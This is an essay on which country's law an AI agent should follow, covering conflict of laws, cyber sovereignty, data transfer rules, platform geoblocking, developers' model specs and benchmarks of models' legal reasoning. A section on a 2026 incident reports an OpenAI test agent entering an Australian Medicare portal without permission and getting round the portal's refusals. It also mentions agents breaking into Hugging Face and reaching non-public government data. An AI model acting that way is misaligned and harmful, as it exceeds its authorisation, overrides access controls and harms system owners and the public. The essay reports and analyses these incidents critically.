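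Telekom Deutschland, whose parent group earned about half its turnover in the United States, cancelled its phone and internet contracts with the Hamburg branch of Bank Melli, an Iranian bank under American sanctions. In December 2021 the EU's highest court held that a company may end a contract without giving reasons, but that if the evidence suggests it did so to comply with an American law listed in the EU's blocking statute, it has to prove otherwise. German judges then had to weigh the statute's purpose against the losses the company would face if it kept the customer. An AI agent managing Telekom's contracts would have risked breaking European law if it cancelled them and exposing the company to American penalties if it didn't.

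### Law that no state made

The rules discussed so far all come from governments or treaties between them. John Griffiths, a legal scholar based in the Netherlands, argued in 1986 that seeing law as only the state's is an ideology, which he called legal centralism. In most societies several bodies of rules operate at once, including those of villages, clans and religious communities. He distinguished weak pluralism, in which the state applies different laws to different groups, from strong pluralism, in which people follow rules that don't come from the state. The anthropologist Sally Engle Merry, reviewing the field in 1988, found such overlaps in industrial countries as well as former colonies. But she worried that the word "law" loses much of its meaning if it covers all social ordering.

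When Vuyo Mgolombane died in South Africa in 2002, an official applied a customary rule that favoured male heirs. Mgolombane's father was to inherit the house, and his two young daughters would get nothing. South Africa's constitution recognizes customary law, but in *Bhe v. Magistrate, Khayelitsha* (2004) the Constitutional Court struck the rule down as discrimination. The Court also noted that the customary law in official books could differ from the law that communities lived by, which changes and is mostly unwritten. An AI trained on those books could enforce a custom that the community had already dropped.

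The scholar Paul Schiff Berman, author of *Global Legal Pluralism* (2012), doubts that anyone should try to find the single right authority. He prefers procedures that make each community take the others' rules into account, such as a court giving national authorities some latitude. This is good advice for institutions that deal with each other repeatedly over years, but it helps much less when an agent has to decide this afternoon whether to list the grandfather's house for sale.

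### How courts choose

Courts often face disputes that span jurisdictions, and they decide separately which court may hear a case and which country's law applies. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) explains that an AI must make the same distinction, since an English judge may apply French law.

The oldest method applies the law of the place where the decisive event happened. In 1892 the Alabama Supreme Court heard the claim of a railway brakeman from Alabama, whose colleagues had carelessly inspected a coupling in that state. The coupling broke a little way over the state line in Mississippi and injured him. Alabama law would have compensated him, but he lost because the court applied the law of Mississippi, where the accident happened.

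Partly because of results like that, many courts began applying the law most closely connected to the whole matter, judged by where the parties live, where they dealt with each other and where the goods are. Under another method, from the American scholar Brainerd Currie, a court considers why each state has its rule and whether applying it to the case would serve that purpose. In *Babcock v. Jackson* (1963), a New York passenger sued her New York driver over a crash in Ontario, where the law barred such claims to protect insurers from fraud. New York's highest court applied New York law, reasoning that Ontario had no stake in protecting a New York driver's insurer.

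Suppose Marta asks her AI agent to buy a vintage motorcycle. The agent misreads a price and agrees to pay 90,000 euros for one worth 9,000. The dealer lives in a second country, where the motorcycle will stay for restoration. The agent runs on a server in a third country and sent its acceptance from there. In the server's country, an AI's contract always binds its user. In the dealer's country, a mistaken buyer may cancel for a 10 percent fee. In Marta's country, a consumer may cancel any purchase by an AI for free.

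If a court asks where the contract was made, the answer is arguably the server's country, and Marta owes 90,000. If it asks which country has the closest connection to the contract, the answer is the dealer's, where the seller, the motorcycle and the work are, and she owes 9,000. If it compares the countries' interests, it can rule out the server's country, because neither party lives there. But Marta's government has a reason to protect her, and the dealer's has a reason to protect him. Currie thought a court in either of those two countries should apply its own country's law, so Marta owes nothing if she sues at home and 9,000 if the dealer sues first in his country.

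Real law avoids some of this. Businesses usually name the governing law in their contracts, and in the EU a consumer generally keeps the protection of her home country's law if the seller marketed there. Neither settles what the parties owe to strangers, such as a pedestrian whom the motorcycle later hits.

### Choosing a jurisdiction for an AI

Each of these methods assumes a court that belongs to a country and has rules for such cases, but an AI agent doesn't belong to a country in this way. Kolt and colleagues list the places whose law it might follow, which are where it operates, where its servers are, where its developer, deployer or user is based, and where the people affected by its actions are. They suggest that an agent could use location data and contract terms to identify the right jurisdiction, then look up its current law in a database. They want developers to test how accurately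 systems do this. But in Marta's case, an agent with every fact right could still reach different answers depending on which method its designers had picked. Kolt and colleagues leave open whether legislators, courts, developers or users should pick the method.

The proposal for law-following AI has the same gap. O'Keefe et al. (2025) end it with ten open questions, including which laws an agent must follow, but by this they mean which kinds of law, such as those against murder or jaywalking. None of the ten is about which jurisdiction's law applies. Having the agent predict a court's ruling doesn't settle that. They compare such predictions to those American federal judges make about how a state's highest court would decide an unsettled point, but those judges already have a rule for choosing which state's law to use. In reporting on the later workshop, O'Keefe and colleagues mention differences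 between jurisdictions mainly as a limit on tests of legal AI, since a good score on one country's law proves little about performance on another's.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Legal Alignment*, an interview in The Regulatory Review, Jack Boeglin, who worked with Kolt on the survey, says the variation in laws is a strength because an AI that follows local law would adapt to local values. He adds that a developer might reasonably decline to align its system with the laws of a country whose values it rejects, much as some companies refuse to sell there. That may be right for a law that persecutes people. But in Kashmir or Taiwan, a developer that chose which government's law its system should follow would be taking a side, perhaps without noticing.

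Outsiders cannot easily check which law an agent has followed. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), current protocols can show that an agent exists and had technical permission to act, but not what legal authority it acted under or whether anyone validly granted that authority.

### Rules of thumb and where they fail

An AI could obey the strictest law that might apply. This rule works when one law forbids what another allows, as with the London insurers, but not when each law forbids what the other requires, as with Telekom. It also lets the most repressive government restrict what the AI does for people in other countries. Hong Kong's 2020 national security law covers offences that non-residents commit abroad, so an AI following this rule would refuse to help a Canadian in Toronto write an article calling for Hong Kong's independence.

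The law of the place of effect protects people who never agreed to deal with the agent, and it has a respectable precedent in the *Lotus* judgment. But an online article may have effects in fifty countries at once. The rule also binds people to a government they are trying to escape, like the woman who wants to leave her country without an exit permit. In northern Cyprus it doesn't settle which law governs, since the pool would be dug on land claimed under two legal systems.

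Stopping to ask a human seems safest and leaves the choice with someone accountable, but it may not settle whose law applies. The Orams would have told their agent that the garden was theirs. Pausing can also favour one side. If Telekom's agent had cut off the bank's lines while it waited for an answer, it would have done what the American sanctions were meant to achieve, and the EU statute also covers deliberate omissions.

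A combination would do better than any of these alone. An agent could hold back when one law forbids an act that the others allow, unless the prohibition violates basic rights or depends on a conquest that states have a duty not to recognize. When one law requires what another forbids, it could leave things as they are and pass the decision to a person who is answerable under both. Someone would still have to judge which rights are basic, and governments disagree about that too.

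### The dam

Both states that claim the valley probably make it a crime to operate somebody else's dam, so the city's agent needn't choose between them on that question. The choice would matter only if one state required the gates to be opened and the other forbade it. The place of effect wouldn't settle that conflict, because the harm would occur in the city if the gates stayed closed and in the valley if they were opened.

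The distinction between title and control is more useful. The agent should first call whichever state actually runs the valley's police, because that state can clear the fields and the agent can call it without conceding anything about who owns the land. This holds even if that state took the valley by force last year, because the Namibia exception protects acts such as moving farmers out of danger.

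If nobody answers, the agent can look for rules that the two states' laws share. If both allow a defence of necessity, the city's officials could rely on it in either court, and the agent would not have to work out which state the valley belongs to.

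## How far state borders reach into networks and data

An email between two people in the same office in Lyon can pass through three countries. The network uses whichever route works, and the provider may keep copies in Ireland and Finland. In 2017 Google told an American court that it automatically moved some customers' data between data centres, so parts of a single file could be in different countries at once.

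Governments disagree about how far their borders reach online. The Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence (CCDCOE), a NATO-accredited research centre in Estonia, publishes many of their official statements in its online toolkit. Germany says there are no cyber borders separate from physical ones, because all online activity depends on people and equipment in physical places. Poland claims power over data and equipment, and over users in its territory. France also counts the effects that a foreign state produces on French territory by digital means. Switzerland concedes that some data may have no definite location.

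States' claims to jurisdiction over networks and data overlap. If someone in Lagos alters a German patient's records on an American company's server in Dublin, Ireland can claim jurisdiction because of the server, Germany because of the patient, the United States because of the company, and Nigeria because of the person who altered the records.

### Whether entering a computer is a breach

A state that sends police into another country without permission violates that country's sovereignty. Lawyers disagree about whether it also does so by accessing a computer there from its own territory.

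The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), which legal experts wrote at CCDCOE's invitation, binds no state but has shaped the debate. Its Rule 4 reads: "A State must not conduct cyber operations that violate the sovereignty of another State." According to CCDCOE, the experts agreed unanimously that sovereignty is a rule a state can break and not only a principle behind other rules. They thought a state breaks it by causing physical damage on another's territory, or a loss of function serious enough to require repairing or replacing equipment. They couldn't agree about lesser effects. In their view, a state also breaks the rule by interfering with work that only governments do, such as running elections, even if it damages nothing. Most thought that spying from a distance was not a violation in itself.

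The United Kingdom denies that sovereignty in itself prohibits cyber operations. Its attorney general, Jeremy Wright, said in 2018 that he could not derive a specific ban from it beyond the existing ban on coercive intervention. CCDCOE's *National position of the United Kingdom (2021)* adds that a prohibition must be clearly established in customary law or a treaty. The United States has not gone so far, but it holds that entering a foreign computer remotely isn't unlawful in itself, and it points out that most states collect intelligence abroad. *Sovereignty in Cyberspace* suggests that states hesitant to accept a rule value their own freedom to operate abroad more than protection from others.

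A 2019 French defence ministry paper treats any unauthorized entry by a state into French systems as at least a possible breach of sovereignty. The African Union, which has 55 member states, went further in January 2024. Its position, reproduced in CCDCOE's *Common position of the African Union (2024)*, treats any unauthorized access by a state to equipment on another's territory as unlawful, with no minimum level of harm. The Union argues that a harm threshold would mainly benefit the states with the best hackers. It borrows this point from *Corfu Channel*, in which the International Court of Justice rejected Britain's justification for sweeping mines in Albanian waters, partly because only the strongest states could use such a right.

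*Cyber Espionage and Public International Law* (2024) argues that the African Union's statement makes it very hard to keep claiming that spying is lawful, and Opinio Juris' *The African Union (Rightly) Endorses Pure Sovereignty in Cyberspace* (2024) also defends the Union's view. The fact that states keep spying on each other is evidence against that view. But they do it secretly and seldom claim a right to do it, and on the reasoning in *Nicaragua*, a breach that nobody openly defends does little to weaken a rule. This reply assumes that the rule exists, which Britain disputes. An AI agent could avoid the dispute by never entering a foreign system without permission, but a government could not then use it to spy in that way.

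China's doctrine of cyber sovereignty covers information as well as machines. Xi Jinping promoted it at a 2015 conference in Wuzhen, where he said each country may choose its own way of governing the internet. In 2021 China described sovereignty in cyberspace as legally binding, and called on states not to use technology to undermine one another's political, economic and social stability. A foreign news site might undermine that stability without breaking into any computer. If a student in Chengdu asked about the 1989 Tiananmen killings, an AI that followed this doctrine might have to treat an honest answer as a violation of China's boundary.

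Suppose a state's AI agent, working remotely and without permission, copies a file from a foreign ministry, takes a hospital's booking system offline for a day, or changes entries in a voter register.

| Position | Copying the file | Disabling the booking system | Changing the voter register |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tallinn Manual | Usually no breach | Breach if someone must replace equipment, otherwise disputed | Breach |
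| United Kingdom | No breach | Breach only if it coerces the state | Breach, as an intervention |
| France | Probably a breach | Breach | Breach |
| African Union | Breach | Breach | Breach |
| China | Breach on a broad reading | Breach | Breach |

The English wording of China's statement doesn't make clear whether unauthorized penetration of a network violates sovereignty by itself, because it lists penetration together with the disruption or damage it causes.

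Canada's official statement is more detailed than most on attacks that disable services. It treats an attack that only forces someone to reboot a machine or reinstall its operating system as probably too minor to be a violation. But Canada counts health care as a government function, so blocking patients' records in a way that puts lives at risk would be a violation. The day without bookings falls between these two cases.

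The voter register is the easiest case, but the British explanation for it is a little strained. Chatham House (2019) describes intervention as coercion that takes away a state's free will in order to compel an outcome. A government that doesn't know that someone has altered its register is under no pressure to do anything. Wright nevertheless gave manipulating an election result as an example of unlawful intervention, presumably because the attacker takes the choice away from the state altogether. The African Union avoids part of this problem by holding that coercion need not succeed or remove all choice.

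### Rules for sending data abroad

Governments also try to control data without entering anyone's computer. Localization rules require companies to store data inside the country, and transfer rules set conditions for sending it out.

Chapter V of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, governs transfers of personal data out of Europe. A company first checks whether the European Commission has found that the destination protects data about as well as the EU does. If so, the data can go. If not, the company usually signs standard clauses that bind the recipient to European rules, then checks whether officials in the destination could override them. If they could, the company must add protection, such as encryption with keys that stay in Europe, or send nothing. Exceptions, such as explicit consent, mostly suit occasional transfers.

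The duty to check foreign law comes from *Schrems II* (2020). Max Schrems, an Austrian lawyer, had complained that Facebook's Irish company sent his data to the United States, where intelligence agencies could access it. The EU's highest court struck down the Commission's approval of Privacy Shield, the EU-US arrangement then in force. It found that American surveillance went beyond what was strictly necessary and that Europeans had no proper court to complain to. It upheld the standard clauses on condition that companies check foreign law. In 2023 Ireland's regulator fined Facebook's parent company, Meta, 1.2 billion euros for relying on the clauses without enough protection.

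In 2022 President Biden issued an order that limits American surveillance to what is necessary and proportionate and creates a court to review complaints from abroad. The European Commission approved the EU-US Data Privacy Framework on that basis in July 2023, so American companies that sign up to its principles can receive European data without special contract clauses. Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, challenged the approval, partly because he thought the review court was not independent. The EU's General Court dismissed his case in September 2025, judging the American rules as they stood in 2023, and he appealed to the Court of Justice. The framework would be vulnerable even if he lost, because a later president can revoke the order.

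China requires operators of critical infrastructure to keep personal and important data inside the country. Since it relaxed its rules in March 2024, a company that sends the ordinary personal data of fewer than 100,000 people abroad in a year usually needs no special procedure. For up to a million people, the company needs a standard contract or a certificate, and for more than that it needs a government security assessment. The thresholds for sensitive data, such as medical records, are much lower. Russia has required companies since 2015 to store its citizens' personal data in databases in Russia, and in 2025 it barred them from first collecting the data in a foreign database.

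Under the American CLOUD Act of 2018, a provider subject to American jurisdiction must hand over data it controls if it receives a valid order, wherever the data is stored. The Act grew out of a dispute over a warrant for a customer's emails that Microsoft kept in Dublin. The duty to hand over data stored abroad conflicts with Article 48 of the GDPR, under which a foreign court order doesn't by itself justify a transfer unless it rests on an international agreement. Chinese law forbids companies to give data stored in China to foreign courts or police without official approval. The CLOUD Act also lets approved countries, so far including the United Kingdom and Australia, send their own orders directly to American providers.

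Estimates of the cost of such rules are rough. A 2014 simulation by the European Centre for International Political Economy, a think tank that favours free trade, estimated that localization and related rules would cost China 1.1 percent of its national income and Vietnam 1.7 percent. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank with technology companies among its funders, compared countries in 2021 and found that a one-point rise on its scale of data restrictions went with 7 percent less trade output over five years. Governments that restrict data often restrict trade in other ways too, so the data rules may account for only part of that difference.

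Localization rules can also endanger the data they are meant to protect. Ukrainian law required much government data to stay on servers inside the country until a week before Russia's invasion in 2022, when parliament allowed officials to move it to foreign clouds. According to Microsoft, an early Russian missile attack hit a government data centre.

The benefits are harder to measure. Local storage helps a country's police get evidence, but it also helps a repressive government search its critics' data. It gives little protection against a foreign government that can give orders to the provider. In June 2025 a legal director of Microsoft France told the French Senate under oath that he could not guarantee that American authorities would never obtain French citizens' data without French approval. The EU's transfer rules have achieved more, since the threat of losing European data helped bring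 about Biden's order. It is difficult to tell whether the order protects anybody in practice, because the review court doesn't tell complainants whether American agencies were watching them.

### An assistant in three countries

Lena, in Munich, asks an AI assistant to help her write to an insurer about her sister's illness. An Irish subsidiary of an American company provides the assistant. To answer her, it retrieves its notes on her past conversations from storage in Singapore, runs them through a model in Virginia, and sends the draft to Munich.

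The GDPR covers the notes wherever they are stored or read. The Irish company needs standard contractual clauses to store them in Singapore, unless the European Commission has approved that country, and it needs either those clauses or the Data Privacy Framework to send them to Virginia. Moving the memory to Frankfurt wouldn't remove the requirement for Virginia, because letting somebody abroad read data also counts as a transfer. In 2025 Ireland's regulator fined TikTok 530 million euros, mostly because staff in China could read European users' data remotely. An American court might also order the parent company to hand over the notes, and Singapore's police might seize the server.

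The company's engineers settle most of this before Lena types anything, and the assistant may not know where its model is running. But it can still fetch only the notes it needs for the letter, leave the diagnosis out of its long-term memory, and avoid sending the sister's name to an outside tool whose location it doesn't know. If a court order arrives that European law forbids the company to obey, the assistant should leave the notes where they are and pass the order to the company's lawyers.

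### The Medicare portal

Early on 19 June 2026 in Australia (still 18 June in California), an AI agent entered an Australian government system without permission. OpenAI was testing the agent, an unreleased model without the usual public safeguards, and had asked it to research spending on medicine. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, the agent failed to get non-public data from one health agency, then opened public and non-public files on a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's national health insurance scheme.

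OpenAI found the incident in August, when it reviewed past tests after the Hugging Face break-in. On 10 September, twelve weeks after the incident, it emailed a public inbox that receives security tips. Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, saw the message the next day, confirmed the weakness on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office learned of it on 19 September.

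Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, announced the breach on 24 September. Officials said that the portal held aggregate statistics, and OpenAI's review found no sign that the agent had opened patients' records. The portal had refused some of the agent's requests, but the agent got round the refusals, and Albanese compared it to someone who would not take no for an answer (Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*). Refusing a request is about as clear a boundary as a website can set. A rule against crossing such boundaries without permission would have stopped the agent, whereas a rule against harmful goals would not, because its task was harmless.

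At a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologized. He said the company had waited to report the breach because it wanted to understand the facts, but now thought it better to report even with partial information. He accepted that the Australians might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI's agents had reached data on at least five federal and state government websites, some of it non-public, and that the company had notified more than 100 organizations worldwide of incidents involving its agents. OpenAI had just reported another intrusion to the New South Wales government, this time within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*.

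The parliamentary committee wrote to Albanese a week later. It wanted independent experts placed inside the leading AI companies, and early access to new models for security agencies as a condition of training them in Australia (Xinhua, *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies*, 2026). On 10 November Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations of a separate government review and promised a regulator that could impose large fines (Stanciuc, *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach*, 2026). The government plans to introduce the law in 2027. For now, companies have no new duty, since the review only recommends that officials consider compulsory reporting (EconoTimes, *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks*, 2026).

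It is unclear whether anybody committed a crime. The federal police told the inquiry that they had not begun investigating because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. The government is considering an offence of failing to prevent an AI from breaking the law, which could apply even if nobody at the company intended the breach.

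### Whose act it was

If an American intelligence officer had opened the same files, that would be a breach of Australia's sovereignty under the African Union's position but not under the British one. Both positions apply only to states, however, and OpenAI is a private company. Romania's official statement treats an intrusion without a state behind it as a matter for criminal law.

Under the International Law Commission's 2001 articles, a private act becomes a state's act mainly when the state gave the private party public powers, instructed, directed or controlled it, or later adopted the act as its own. In *Nicaragua* the Court held that American money, weapons and training were not enough to make the United States responsible for the contras' abuses, because responsibility required control of the particular operations in which they were committed. In the *Tehran Hostages* case (1980),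 Iran became responsible for the students' occupation of the American embassy once Iran's leaders approved it and kept it going.

Nothing on the public record suggests that the American government ordered, controlled or approved the agent's visit to the Medicare portal, so the breach was almost certainly not an act of the American state. The United States could still be liable to Australia under the *Corfu Channel* rule, which bars states from knowingly allowing such acts from their territory. But officials can't stop an intrusion they don't know about, and OpenAI noticed this one only in August. The argument for liability gets stronger as disclosures accumulate and governments can see that more intrusions are likely. Even so, Chatham House thinks states need to agree on what this duty requires online before anybody can rely on it.

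A government's use of an AI agent could also make it harder to attribute an intrusion to the state. Suppose a health ministry runs an agent to collect foreign statistics, and the agent breaks into a portal. A state is responsible for its own officials even when they exceed their orders, and it would be odd if replacing the official with software removed that responsibility. If the ministry instead hires a company to run the agent, the answer may change. According to the International Law Commission's commentary, a state that gives lawful instructions to outsiders does not generally take on the risk that they will carry them out unlawfully. Governments would then have a reason to give such work to contractors and avoid asking how it is done. A treaty could remove that reason by making states responsible for any agent that works on their behalf.

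### The dam

Unlike OpenAI's agent, the city's agent acts for a public body, so its acts count as acts of its country. Opening the gates would flood the fields, which is physical damage, and would probably breach sovereignty under the Tallinn Manual's test as well as the French and African ones. Britain would see no breach, since the city isn't trying to coerce anyone.

The operating manual might show whether moving the gates would break the dam, but it could be on the company's network, where the city may read only the water level. Canada doesn't count spying as a breach of sovereignty, so for a Canadian city, opening the manual would violate at most the upstream state's criminal law. Under the African Union's rule, opening it would be unlawful even if it did no harm, unless necessity excused it. The Union has reserved its position on the limits of the necessity defence online.

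Reading the manual does far less harm than opening the gates and could prevent a disaster. So if nobody at the company answers, the agent should ask the city's officials for permission to read the manual before asking about the gates. It should open nothing else, and should immediately tell the company and both governments what it has read.

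## How online platforms and AI services act at borders today

In 2000 anyone in France could bid for Nazi memorabilia on Yahoo's American auction site, although French law makes it a crime to display such things for sale. Two French organizations, including the anti-racism league LICRA, sued. Yahoo replied that it ran the site for Americans and couldn't tell where its visitors were. The judge in *LICRA v. Yahoo* asked three experts, including Vinton Cerf, who helped design the internet, whether this was true. They estimated that Yahoo could recognize about 70 percent of French visitors from their network addresses, and nearly 90 percent if it also asked them for their nationality. In November 2000 the judge gave Yahoo three months to keep French visitors away from the Nazi items or pay a fine of 100,000 francs for each day of delay.

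In January 2001 Yahoo banned such items from its auctions for all users, but said the order was not the reason. Many other websites later adopted the location filtering the experts had described, which lets a site apply French law to visitors in France and American law to visitors in the United States.

Filtering by country doesn't help if the harm comes from visitors abroad. Equustek, a Canadian technology company, accused a former distributor of selling Equustek's designs as its own. The distributor left the province and kept selling online from an unknown location. Google removed the offending pages from its Canadian search site, but buyers elsewhere could still find them. In *Google v. Equustek* (2017), the Supreme Court of Canada upheld an order to remove the distributor's websites from Google's results worldwide. It reasoned that a narrower order wouldn't stop the harm, and that Google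 hadn't shown that obeying would break any other country's law. Google then persuaded an American judge to block enforcement of the order in the United States.

The EU's highest court was more cautious in *Google v. CNIL* (2019). People in the EU can ask a search engine to remove outdated results about them, and CNIL, the French data regulator, had fined Google for not removing them worldwide. The court held that EU law requires removal only for searches made inside the EU, since many countries don't recognize such a right. It left national authorities free to order worldwide removal under their own law.

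Few governments would object to the Canadian order, because most also protect trade secrets. A worldwide order to remove a newspaper article would be more worrying, because it would block the article for readers abroad, much as Hong Kong's security law applies to writers abroad.

### Working out where somebody is

Services usually start with a user's IP address to work out which country the user is in. Registries assign blocks of addresses to network operators, and specialist companies combine those records with other clues to build databases that match addresses to places. A service may also use a phone's GPS location, the country that issued a payment card, or the language setting.

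The signals that platforms use to locate users can all mislead. A virtual private network can make a user in Tehran appear to be in Toronto, and a company may route its staff's traffic through headquarters in another country. The database company MaxMind gave a default position near the middle of the United States to IP addresses that it could not locate more precisely than the country. The journalist Kashmir Hill reported in 2016 that more than 600 million addresses pointed to the same Kansas farm, where police and angry strangers kept turning up to look for stolen phones and missing people. The database was right about the country, but its users mistook the default position for the actual one. An AI that relies on such a database to choose which country's law applies needs to know how reliable each entry is.

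Some online maps show borders differently depending on the viewer's country. The journalist Greg Bensinger reported in *The Washington Post* in 2020 that Google Maps drew Kashmir as fully Indian for viewers in India and showed a dotted line to viewers elsewhere. Crimea had a solid border for viewers in Russia and a dashed one for most others. The Indian version keeps Google within Indian law, which punishes publishing maps that contradict the official one. But a student in Delhi sees no sign that the border is disputed, as they would if Google showed everyone a dashed line.

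### Who can use an AI service

OpenAI and Anthropic publish lists of the countries they serve, which leave out China and Russia. In September 2025 Anthropic also began refusing any company more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in a country it doesn't serve. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore therefore loses access, while an independent firm there keeps it. Anthropic argued that such subsidiaries could otherwise pass its technology on to their parent companies.

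Regulators also block services, and providers have responded differently. In 2023, Italy's data regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI blocked Italian visitors, added privacy information and an age check, and returned within about a month. In January 2025, the same regulator questioned DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, which replied that it didn't operate in Italy and that European law didn't apply to it. The regulator ordered it to stop processing Italians' data. That February, South Korea's regulator suspended new downloads of DeepSeek's app. The company admitted that it had neglected South Korean privacy law, changed its policy, and was back in app stores there by the end of April.

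Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, in January 2026 after users made sexual images of real people with it. The social network X, where many of the images appeared, then stopped users from making images of real people in revealing clothes, but only in places where doing so is illegal.

Sometimes a provider withholds only one feature from a region. In April 2025 OpenAI let ChatGPT draw on all of a user's past conversations, but not at first in the EU, Britain or Switzerland. That month Meta released its Llama 4 models under a licence that denied direct rights in them to individuals domiciled in the EU and companies with their main place of business there. Because the licence depends on domicile, it would still bar an engineer domiciled in France who was on holiday in Brazil, whom location filtering would miss.

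The EU's AI Act reaches further than any of these rules. Under Article 2 it covers anyone who puts an AI system on the EU market, wherever they are based, and anyone established in the EU who uses one professionally. It also covers providers and professional users elsewhere if somebody uses the system's output in the EU. If a recruiter in Nairobi uses AI to rank applicants for a bank in Vienna, the Act applies to the recruiter, and its stricter duties for hiring tools will also apply once they take effect. The Act's preamble narrows this to output intended for use in the EU, so a recruiter who did not intend the ranking to be used there would not be covered. The preamble also says that developers who sell general-purpose models in the EU should follow EU copyright rules wherever they trained the models.

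The EU has a voluntary code of practice for developers of general-purpose AI models. Signatories commit to describing how they intend a model to behave, including the topics it should refuse, according to *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, published by the research institute GovAI.

### What developers tell their models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025 version) says models should obey "applicable local law for local deployments". Which law applies may depend on where the developer and the user are. If a law forces the model to leave out information, the model must tell the user what type of information is missing and why. OpenAI's "red-line principles", which include a ban on helping with persecution or mass surveillance, limit how far a model may go to satisfy local law.

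In an earlier version of OpenAI's Model Spec, the rule to comply with the law was one of the top-level rules, as the blogger thezvi noted in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. By October 2025 it was one level lower, where OpenAI can vary it between products but developers and users can't change it. OpenAI has since revised the document. The summary of the August 2026 changes in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) doesn't mention local law.

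On property, OpenAI tells its models to respect creators' rights, for example by refusing to get past a newspaper's paywall. It also forbids hacking unless "applicable instructions" explicitly authorize it. Those instructions come from OpenAI, the developer or the user, but the right to permit entry to a computer belongs to its owner. A user who authorized a break-in to a competitor's computers would satisfy this clause, so the rule about obeying the law and other limits would have to protect the competitor.

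Anthropic's January 2026 constitution relies more on judgement. Claude should weigh the rule of law and legitimate authority against other values, such as privacy and political freedom. To judge whether somebody's power is legitimate, it should consider whether they gained it by a fair process, whether courts or elections can check it, and whether they act openly. Claude should support such checks even where no law requires them, including in countries where the government has abolished them.

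These rules are clearest when only one law plausibly applies. OpenAI's rule on local law doesn't cover cases where the developer's country requires what the user's country forbids, and it gives no special weight to the law that applies to a third person affected by the model's act. Anthropic's three tests help to judge a government's legitimacy, but not to choose between two legitimate governments. None of these passages goes as far as the sovereignty clause that Patell and Guest propose.

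A written rule also doesn't guarantee that models will follow it. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's rules for its models tells them to act as if their side effects are real, even if they are probably in a test. OpenAI conceded in the same document that its models did not yet fully follow it. Nine months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test.

### Testing whether models know where they are

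An early test, *This Land is {Your, My} Land* (2023), asked models which country each of 251 disputed territories belonged to. It used 726 multiple-choice questions, written in English and in every claimant's language. The questions about the Spratly Islands, for example, were in English, Chinese, Tagalog and Vietnamese. The answers changed with the language, so a model could support each claimant's case to its own citizens. Those models are now long out of date, but later work has found a similar effect with law.

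Wang and Suresh (2026), in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, tested seven American and Chinese models on 60 short prompts about matters such as unemployment insurance. The prompts named no country, and each was given in English and Chinese under three sets of instructions. A bilingual annotator labelled the country that each of the 2,520 answers assumed. When the instructions required a single answer, 74.5 percent of the answers to English prompts assumed American rules, and 53.3 percent of the answers to Chinese prompts assumed China's. Chinese models also assumed American rules when the prompt was in English. Without that requirement, many answers compared several countries or stayed general, but all seven models still tended towards American rules in English and China's in Chinese.

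A Chinese-speaking nurse in Rotterdam could therefore get fluent advice on Chinese unemployment insurance. Wang and Suresh recommend that models ask where the user is or state which country an answer covers. Their prompts were bare phrases, and real questions might contain more clues about the country. They also can't tell whether the training data, the translation of the prompts or hidden instructions from the provider caused the results.

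A model that knows the country still has to apply the right law, and it may know one place's law better than another's, as *Place Matters* (2025) warns. *CrossLex* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested models on the same problems under the laws of China, California and Germany. In one case, a 16-year-old buys a paid online membership. In China the contract may depend on the guardian's approval, in California the teenager may be able to cancel it, and in Germany it may need a parent's consent. The test has 6,149 questions in three formats, based on 55 legal issues. The table gives the percentage of questions that four leading models got right.

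| Model | Conclusion under one named law | Correct set of three conclusions | Each conclusion matched to its law |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 99.6 | 98.1 | 43.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98.3 | 98.7 | 86.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100.0 | 99.1 | 40.5 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 97.8 | 99.6 | 71.8 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that models can recognize the right legal conclusions and still attach them to the wrong country. The near-perfect scores are partly a product of the method, because three other AI models had to agree on a question's answer before it could enter the test. That filter also makes the low scores suspicious, since GPT-5.5 had to get each question right, yet its successor failed most of the matching questions. GPT-5.6 matched each country correctly only about half the time, so when it missed one country it nearly always missed all three. Real confusion about the law would probably produce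 more partial mistakes, so some of the failures may come from the format of the model's answers.

Citations were weak even where the answers were right. On the questions about one named law, GPT-5.6's citations scored 60 out of 100. They would often have misled a user who wanted to check which country's law an answer relied on.

Both studies measure what models write. An agent that signs a lease or moves money may have better information about where it is, but its mistakes are harder to undo.

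### When the local law is repressive

*OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi's G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* (Albergotti, February 2026) reported that OpenAI was helping to build a version of ChatGPT for the government of the United Arab Emirates, possibly with content restrictions. One person who had worked on it said the Emirates hoped it would follow the monarchy's political line. The ordinary ChatGPT would stay available there, but it would withhold content that Emirati law forbids and tell users it was doing so.

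OpenAI promised in *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) that adapting ChatGPT to a country may change its language or tone but not "the substance or balance of facts presented". The promise covers products OpenAI offers directly to consumers, so a version built for a government's own staff may fall outside it, though the ban on helping with persecution would still apply.

The main argument for adapting to local law is that a company that refuses often has to leave the country. A student in Dubai would then lose help with chemistry because the company wouldn't restrict what its assistant says about the monarchy. Local employees may face prison if the company defies the law, and a foreign company has no mandate from the population to decide which of the country's laws to follow. Boeglin's point that local law reflects local values also has some merit, since even a repressive state's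 traffic and family laws may have wide support.

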